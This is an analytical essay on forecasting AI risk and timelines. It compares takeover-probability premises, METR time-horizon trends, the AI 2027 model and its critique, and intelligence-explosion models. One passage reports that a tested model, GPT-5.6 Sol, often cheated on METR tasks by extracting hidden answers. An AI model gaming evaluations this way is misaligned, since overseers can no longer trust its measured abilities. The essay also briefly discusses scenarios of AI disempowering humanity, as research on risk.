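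Dung's bounds also hold only if the probabilities for the listed stories are right. If every probability is set to 50%, Carlsmith's six steps give a lower bound of 1.6% and the four safeguards give an upper bound of 6.25%. The resulting range looks fairly precise even though it uses no evidence.

### Where evidence could change the answer

Better data on AI would not settle the dispute over Bates's survey, in which one set of answers produces anything from 1.6% to 17.3%. Nor would it settle how many unknown safeguards to add to the four-safeguard model. The gap between Carlsmith and Soares is different, because they put their figures into the same three premises. Replacing Carlsmith's figures with Soares's one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

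| Figure taken from Soares | Carlsmith's total rises from 4.6% to |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives by 2070 | 6% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 12% |
| Unsafe systems go on to disempower humanity | 22% |

Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about the last premise, and their reasons are about how the world works. Soares thinks that high-quality reasoning is the main thing an AI would need to overpower humanity, for instance by designing microscopic machines, and that this ability could appear suddenly. Carlsmith replies that technologies such as aircraft improved gradually, and that stories of a sudden takeover are harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Researchers can study parts of this dispute, such as how suddenly new abilities appear as AI systems grow.

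Bates found a similar pattern in the survey. The self-described experts put the chance that humanity would fail to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the other respondents gave roughly even odds. This one question accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals.

A premise can also come true after an estimate is made. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's first two premises have already come true can set both to 100%, and the other four figures then multiply to 9.9%. They should reconsider those four as well, because the date when advanced AI arrives may affect the later steps. Soares, for one, would give humanity much better odds if it arrived after 2070.

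## How does the assumed growth curve set the arrival date?

Carlsmith's first premise depends on when advanced AI arrives, and many recent forecasts of that date extend one series of measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives each system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on its own.

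METR can measure today's horizon. But to predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to replace a company's programmers, a forecaster also has to choose the horizon that would mark the milestone and the curve that leads there from today's horizon.

### Infinitely many doublings in 60 months

In exponential growth the doubling time is constant. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

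H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

Reaching a target H* takes T × log₂(H*/H₀) months, so doubling the target or halving the starting horizon adds T months.

Superexponential growth is anything faster than this. The version common in AI forecasting shortens each doubling by a fixed fraction, α. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 6 months, 5.4 months, 4.86 months and so on, and the first n of them take

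6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 60 months without passing it, so infinitely many doublings finish within that time. For other values of T and α, the limit is T/α.

| Growth in the horizon | Constant six-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 60 months | 39 months |
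| 1-million-fold (20 doublings) | 120 months | 53 months |
| 1-trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 240 months | 59 months |
| Infinite | never | 60 months |

Solving for the horizon gives H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/60)^6.6, where 6.6 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. The denominator reaches zero at 60 months, so the curve becomes infinite then regardless of the starting horizon or the target. That date depends heavily on α. With reductions of 5% the curve becomes infinite at 120 months, with 15% at 40 months, and with no reduction it never does.

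### The timelines model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. An accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it would first double in 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters, guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while the other, Eli Lifland, guessed 10 years.

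The model gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last (α = 10%), about the same weight to exponential growth, and the remaining 10% to slower growth. If the doubling time stays constant, and a month has 167 working hours, Jurkovic's threshold is 45 months away and Lifland's is 73. If each doubling takes 10% less time, they are 29 and 37 months away. Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months under exponential growth but 8 under superexponential growth. The simulation then shortened all these times to allow for AI speeding up AI research, so even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially.

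titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the superexponential curve would reach infinity within a few years from almost any starting point. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because the exponential runs now needed 36 more doublings, which would take about 13 years, not counting any speed-up from AI research. The superexponential runs needed at most 15 more months. The starting horizon, the one input that METR had measured, therefore had almost no effect on the superexponential runs, which made up nearly half of the forecast.

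The critique found the published reasons for the curve weak. One was that companies now release their systems sooner after training them. But that would mean true progress was slower than the release dates suggest, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that the horizon had recently doubled every 3.5 months, against 7 months over the whole period since 2019. That rested on a few data points, and a one-off gain from new training methods could explain it. A third was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. This matches the 10% reductions, since each step is about six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. But titotal doubted the premise, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

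The critique also found places where the text and the code did not match:

- The authors' preferred second method began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In the code, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand instead. Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the 80% interval from the fit.
- A widely shared graph showed a curve on which each doubling was 15% easier than the last. The model used 10%, and the curve in the graph had not come from the model.
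- Running the simulation backwards implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%.

Even a model without errors would have had little data to constrain its curve, because METR had only 11 data points at the time. The critic titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three free parameters, and both matched about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. The critique then set out six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points matter, though titotal endorsed none of them.

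| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never becomes infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
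| Exponential at first, then levelling off | never | never |

### What the authors defended and what they corrected

The authors agreed that many curves fit the past data, and said they relied more on conceptual arguments than on the recent speed-up. After further thought, they wanted to give superexponential growth a higher probability than their original 45%.

Their main argument starts from METR's definition, which measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. Suppose an AI eventually becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length. Then no task that people can do is too long for it, so its horizon is infinite. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must go from minutes to infinity in a finite number of steps, and an exponential curve can't reach infinity that way. They think growth is more likely to accelerate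 gradually than suddenly at the end, so they expect the acceleration to show up earlier. They accept that even a superintelligent system might have a finite horizon, but think this is less likely.

The second argument is that very long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, each piece of which helps with only some tasks, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning, division of work and correction of mistakes. These skills apply at every level of a long project, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once.

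They also answered the 15-nanosecond test, arguing that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time is back to 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. The starting point then has a large effect on the arrival date, because the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years and reaching 15 minutes takes about 160 years.

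This is a good answer to the test as the Reddit user ran it, but it doesn't support the value of α with data. The argument from infinite horizons shows at most that α is above zero. If each doubling took only 1% less time than the last, the horizon would still become infinite after about 37 years, but Jurkovic's threshold would be 43 months away, almost the same as the 45 months under exponential growth. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman coder doesn't need an infinite horizon, only one longer than anything a person could achieve in a lifetime, which an exponential curve can reach.

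Lifland also tried to estimate how difficulty changes with task length before working out what his answers implied for the curve. The estimates suggested that substantial acceleration would begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, later than in the model's curve. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was comparably simple. He described his intuitions as weak evidence that still mattered because so little other evidence exists.

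The authors accepted several of the other criticisms. The unrealistic picture of past progress came from an error in how the code interpolated the speed-up from AI research, and fixing that error alone delayed the median arrival by nine months. They agreed that the graph should have shown a curve from the model, and later found a separate coding error in the curve it did show. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

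Corrections prompted by both critiques, along with a few of the authors' own, moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors called the change substantial but normal for a young field, and said that 30% is still a serious chance. They defended publishing by arguing that people who plan careers or policies have to assume some date anyway, and that a flawed model together with intuition is better than intuition alone.

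### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with a new one, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. The horizon no longer grows directly with time. It grows with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. The forecast takes four steps:

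1. Choose the horizon that an automated coder would need.
2. Choose how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Lifland's median for this factor is 0.92, so each doubling needs 8% less growth in effective compute than the one before. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth.
3. Work out how much effective compute the chosen horizon requires.
4. Simulate how fast effective compute grows, given the supply of chips and researchers and the help that AI gives them.

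The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old one's. Most of the delay came from a revised estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The authors said these changes to the model had shifted their views more than the new evidence had.

The arrival date still depended heavily on the factor in step 2. One commenter on titotal's critique set it to 1 and found that the automated coder did not arrive until 2042. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that this factor alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine the factor's value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

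Kwa's own model leaves out the time horizon, rules out superexponential growth in capability and has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032, so an early date doesn't require a superexponential horizon. The early date in this model comes from fast growth in computing power and software efficiency, and from AI doing a growing share of the research. Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", so the agreement between the two models only modestly supports either.

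By August 2026 the group no longer relied on horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which presents the latest version of the model, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now also estimate when the automated coder will arrive from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They give uplift the most weight.

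The growth curve matters less in the uplift method, as a simplified version shows. Daniel Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and expects the automated coder to arrive when uplift reaches 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date in the spring of 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same growth would take 8.9 doublings and the date would be the spring of 2030. A better measurement of current uplift would therefore change this forecast, whereas changing the starting value of the superexponential curve in the AI 2027 model barely changed the arrival date.

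All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they concede they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

### Which curve do the data of 2026 favour?

The first apparent test came in August 2025, when METR measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against AI 2027, whose graph showed about four hours by the end of that year. The measurement did count against the graph, but hardly against the model. Without speed-ups from AI research, the model's superexponential curve rises from 15 minutes in April 2025 to 54 minutes in December, and its exponential curve rises to 51, a difference too small for any measurement of horizons to detect.

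METR's data show that growth has become faster. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, but 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. The old tasks had given 165.3 days for the same recent period, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's longer tasks went to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

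Faster growth since 2023 counts against a single exponential running from 2019, but it doesn't show that each doubling is shorter than the last. Growth at 130.8 days per doubling gives about 8.4 doublings in three years. If each of these had been 10% shorter than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen from about 187 days to about 77. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, or roughly 120 to 135 days (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That is close to the average for the whole period and well above 77 days. It is weak evidence against the 10% curve, since it is a forecaster's input rather than a separate measurement.

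A temporary burst of growth would also fit. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Companies have been expanding this training from a small base, but they can't keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The essay therefore forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

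METR can no longer measure the newest systems well, although they should be the most informative. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The effect was smaller on older systems, so the correction changed the shape of the trend as well as its level. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure has a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range, whereas the two curves from the AI 2027 model, again without speed-ups from AI research, differ by only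 a factor of 2.2 by December 2026.

METR's latest update on public systems, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The best evidence of acceleration in 2026 comes from a different measure, an internal index that combines many test scores, which METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. All these values indicate acceleration, but 1.1 would be a very small change. Outsiders can't check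 much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Because of this assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided that developers don't deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The new forecast is based mainly on AI speeding up research, which the AI Futures Model counts separately from the factor in step 2. It therefore gives little support to the claim that doublings become easier as horizons grow.

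Progress has also been slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, at least until recently. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later data raised the estimate to about 75%. At 75%, the automated coder would still arrive in mid-2027.

The 2026 data count fairly strongly against continued growth at the average pace since 2019, and moderately in favour of acceleration over time. They barely distinguish a faster exponential from a curve on which each doubling is inherently easier than the last. The difference should become easier to see, because the two AI 2027 curves would reach about 25 hours and 345 hours by October 2027. Both are above 16 hours, so METR will need longer tasks to tell them apart.

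## What decides whether a model predicts an intelligence explosion?

Once AI systems can do all of an AI company's research, they can improve their own software, meaning everything that makes AI better without more computing power, such as algorithms, training data and training methods. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, and these improve the software again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software on existing chips might be enough to cause such an explosion, in response to a common objection from sceptics that new chips take years to make.

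### The threshold at r = 1

The loop doesn't have to accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. The returns to software research, r, measure how quickly this happens, where r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Suppose the efficiency of a company's AI software has just doubled, so the company can run twice as many AI researchers. The time to the next doubling depends on how much more research it takes than the last one did.

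| r | Research for the next doubling | AI researchers | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | twice as many | twice as long |
| 1 | twice as much | twice as many | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | twice as many | 0.7 times as long |

If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r stays above 1, the time per doubling shrinks by a constant fraction, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as with the superexponential time horizons. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the boost from automation fades.

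In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months. But the uncertainty ranges extend below 1, and Ho and Whitfill call their measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect.

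Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* questions what those data measure. Much of the past gain in efficiency might have come from a few changes that help more as computing power grows, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. A company improving software on a fixed stock of chips couldn't rely on such gains.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how far the loop would go. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant from then on. Each run has three rules:

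1. Software had been doubling every three months. The run divides this time by an initial speed-up, so a speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take 11 days.
2. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The input p allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and sharing the same chips. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%.
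3. With every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount. It reaches zero when software hits its limits, and progress stops.

| Input | Range | Median | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 8 | log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | log-uniform |
| Distance to software limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 to 16 | 11 | uniform |
| Effect of extra parallel researchers, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | log-uniform |

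One order of magnitude of efficiency equals about a year of AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone would need to make six years' worth of gains to produce three years of AI progress. In 57% of their model's runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years do. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

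The evidence for the initial speed-up comes mostly from asking researchers. Answers from five AI researchers imply software progress about 10 times as fast, or 28 times when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers thought that working with only a tenth of their computing power would slow them by 40%, which implies a factor of 21. A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative.

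### Where the 60% chance of acceleration comes from

Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up at about 60%. A log-uniform prior from 0.4 to 3.6 gives this answer without the simulation, because ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%, of its probability lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

The same end points give different answers if the distribution between them changes. A modeller could treat either r or 1/r as uniform, since 1/r is the number of times research must double for software to double once. The last two columns below are approximate recalculations, except in Forethought's own row, which shows the published figures. The same method gives 57% and 17% for that row, which is close.

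| Prior on r between 0.4 and 3.6 | Chance that r exceeds 1 | Three years in one | Ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in r | 81% | 80% | 30% |
| Log-uniform (Forethought) | 58% | 57% | 18% |
| Uniform in 1/r | 33% | 33% | 7% |

The log-uniform prior has the advantage of giving the same result for r and 1/r. Its range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, so whether acceleration is more likely than not depends on whether the median is above 1. Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 through a series of adjustments.

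| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
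| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Some of these steps rest on data. The hardware adjustment, for example, compares two measured doubling times for image-recognition efficiency, 9 months and 16 months. The capability adjustment is a judgement between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity.

Either step is large enough to change the conclusion. Without the capability adjustment, the median would be 0.6 and the chance of acceleration 27%. Without the hardware adjustment, the median would be 2.1 and the chance 84%. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only efficiency gains and get an r of 1 to 2, but this check leaves out the last three adjustments in the table. If those apply equally here, r falls to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the case for acceleration depends heavily on the value assigned to better capabilities.

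### How the limits cap the result

No run can produce ten years of progress if software reaches its limits before then. With a uniform distribution from 6 to 16, the limits allow ten years or more in 60% of runs, so the headline chance can't exceed 60% whatever the other inputs are. If the distance to those limits were log-uniform too, as the paper's summary suggests, the cap would be ln(16/10) / ln(16/6), or 48%, and the 18% would fall to about 14%. The uniform version is easy to defend because orders of magnitude are already logarithmic, so a uniform distribution over them is log-uniform in efficiency itself.

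Davidson and Houlden also conclude that AI progress over a year "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift", which they consider more reliable than their exact numbers. This conclusion follows from the top of the range alone, because no run allows more than 16 years of progress in total.

They built the range in two parts. The first compares the computation that might train the initial AI researchers, about 10²⁸ operations, with the 10²⁴ or so that a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. The gap is four orders of magnitude, which they widened to between two and six. The second part estimates how far human learning is from the best possible. It multiplies seven guesses, including:

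- 10 to 100,000 times for the brain seeing too little data for its size
- 3 to 300 times for better data
- 3 to 100 times for escaping the brain's physical constraints
- 3 to 30 times for fundamentally better learning algorithms

Multiplying the low ends together gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they cut it to 10.

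The seven factors are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends. If each varies independently and log-uniformly, with no reduction for overlap, the total distance exceeds ten orders of magnitude in more than 90% of draws instead of 60%. The allowance for overlap therefore has a large effect on the result, and it is a judgement with no calculation behind it.

A reader of the paper asked why the guess for the gain from better learning algorithms was 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, given that known physical limits hardly constrain it. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make people overestimate the evidence. Davidson agreed that this factor was especially ungrounded, since it stood for every improvement nobody had listed. Davidson also accepted that a much wider range, with more probability on dramatic explosions, would be fair, and that the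 paper had probably understated the uncertainty. The paper gained extra warnings as a result.

Davidson thought the estimate contained some evidence. Ten orders of magnitude is far more than machine learning has ever gained in efficiency, and experts thought of several large improvements on the brain when they might have thought of none. Davidson also saw this as uncertainty about the world rather than a flaw in the model, which at least makes the effect of that uncertainty visible.

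Raising the top of the range from 16 to 30 would lift the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to about a third. Another reader removed the limits and got about 60%, which is roughly the chance that r starts above 1. Davidson pointed out that the model could also overstate this chance. In the model, an r that starts at 3.6 stays above 1 for 72% of the distance to the limits, but actual returns might collapse much earlier.

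Changing these inputs changes the result substantially in one of the paper's variants. The variant starts before full automation, when software is further from its limits and returns are better, and uses 0.57 to 5.1 for r and 9 to 19 for the limits. This nearly doubles the chance of ten years of progress in one year, to 32%, but Forethought still describes its broad conclusion as unchanged.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

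AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in this scenario their number grows while the computing power stays fixed. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In all of these runs, Forethought makes the structural assumption that this elasticity is exactly 1.

The table shows how total research effort changes when labour grows 900-fold, as it does at the start of Forethought's scenario, and computing power stays constant. It weights the two inputs equally and doesn't account for duplicated work.

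| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2.58 | about 300-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and even infinite labour can't raise research effort above a ceiling while computing power stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, that ceiling is twice the starting level. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing or designing experiments better.

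Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1 and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI. They consider this fairly implausible. With Forethought's median inputs and an elasticity of 1, r is 1.2. It would eventually double to 2.4 if labour and computing power were substitutes, and shrink towards zero if they were complements.

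To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used two methods to examine how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

| | Computing power counted in total | Computing power counted in frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
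| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Implication | substitutes | complements |

The second version accounts for the growing size of the best models. If researchers learn mainly from experiments near that size, a laboratory with ten times the computing power and models ten times as large can run no more useful experiments than before. The price of a unit of computing power fell steeply, but the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The same spending therefore suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes in the first version and complements in the second. The second version's estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

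More data of the same kind might not settle this. The first estimate is more than four standard errors above 1, and the second is more than six below it. Both are still more than two standard errors from 1 with the larger Monte Carlo errors that Whitfill and Wu also report. Their robustness tests changed neither answer. Someone who ran only one version could honestly report a clear result with an error bar that excluded the other version's result.

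The data also have serious gaps. The paper reports 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, but the periods it lists add up to 25. More importantly, nobody outside the laboratories knows how much computing power went to research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that the second estimate especially could be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data behind it, but allowing for the size of training runs changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were right.

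The choice therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues see evidence on both sides. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might improve how they do this, but the benefits of some methods may appear only at full scale. Companies could help by disclosing how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

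Other models leave out shortages of computing power or include them alongside other limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour. It states that these conditions don't cover shortages of computing power for training or experiments, so it can't show that such shortages would prevent an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inputs that could each weaken the loop: human labour, and computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training.

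### Why the expected wait can be infinite

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the loop without limits, in which improvements arrive at random times. Despite this randomness, an explosion, meaning infinite growth in a finite time, is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But even if r is certain to be above 1, its exact value affects forecasts of when an explosion would happen.

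Without randomness, the waiting time is 1 / (g × β × (r − 1)), where g is the initial growth rate of software and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Li and colleagues take central values from Chan and colleagues, with β at 1.01 and software initially doubling every 4.5 months.

| r | Time until the explosion |
|---|---|
| 1.386 (central estimate) | 17 months |
| 1.1 | 5 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
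| 1.001 | 536 years |

If r is uncertain and could be any value close to 1, the average wait is infinite. Values between 1.001 and 1.01 are about a tenth as likely as values between 1.01 and 1.1, but the waits are about ten times as long. Each band therefore adds roughly the same amount to the average, about 20 months under the prior that Li and colleagues use, and there are infinitely many such bands between r = 1.1 and r = 1.

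Most waits are still short. Under the prior, r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, and only 7.4% of waits last more than ten years. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and aren't forecasts.

Their result does mean that an average date from such a model is meaningless. A modeller could get a finite average by excluding values of r very close to 1, but the average would depend on the cutoff. Medians and probabilities by a given date don't have this problem. Forethought reports such probabilities, and its model caps software progress, which rules out infinite growth anyway.

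Random timing has a milder effect than uncertainty about r. If r is known to be 1.386 and each improvement doubles the software, the explosion has a 90% chance of arriving between about 10 and 32 months from the start. Very long waits are then extremely rare, so only uncertainty about r makes the average wait infinite.

How sharply progress accelerates depends on more than r. With the central values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. With Forethought's medians, where r is 1.2, the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much extra researchers speed up the work, and only a little comes from r.

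### What the form of the equation decides

The infinite growth in these models comes from an untested assumption. Economists usually assume that software improves at a rate proportional to its current level raised to some power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if growth is at least exponential, this form allows only two possibilities. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power gives infinite growth in a finite time. The power exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

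Other equations produce growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. One example is a rate of improvement proportional to A × log A, where A is the level of software. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. Ord concedes that the range of such equations is narrow and that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find.

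Time lags make the middle ground much wider. An improved system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute to the next one, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose A starts at 1 and the rate of improvement is A². In a continuous model, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A instead grows by A² once per unit of time, it reaches 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it is always finite. A can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time.

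Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which new software starts contributing to research only after a fixed delay. When r is 1.386, any delay prevents the software level from becoming infinite in a finite time. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of the software level doubles about every six months.

Training runs can currently take three months or more. Forethought tested whether retraining would slow the explosion and found that it made almost no difference. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year was still 57%. But Forethought assumed that companies can keep shortening their training runs as progress speeds up, so the test doesn't show what would happen if runs had a minimum length, which Ord considers very likely.

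Progress could still be fast with a minimum cycle time. Even if AI only made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, society would face a decade of progress every year. Ord thinks the early part of an explosion could still follow the standard equations closely, as cycles speed up from human to machine pace, before growth settles into a very fast exponential.

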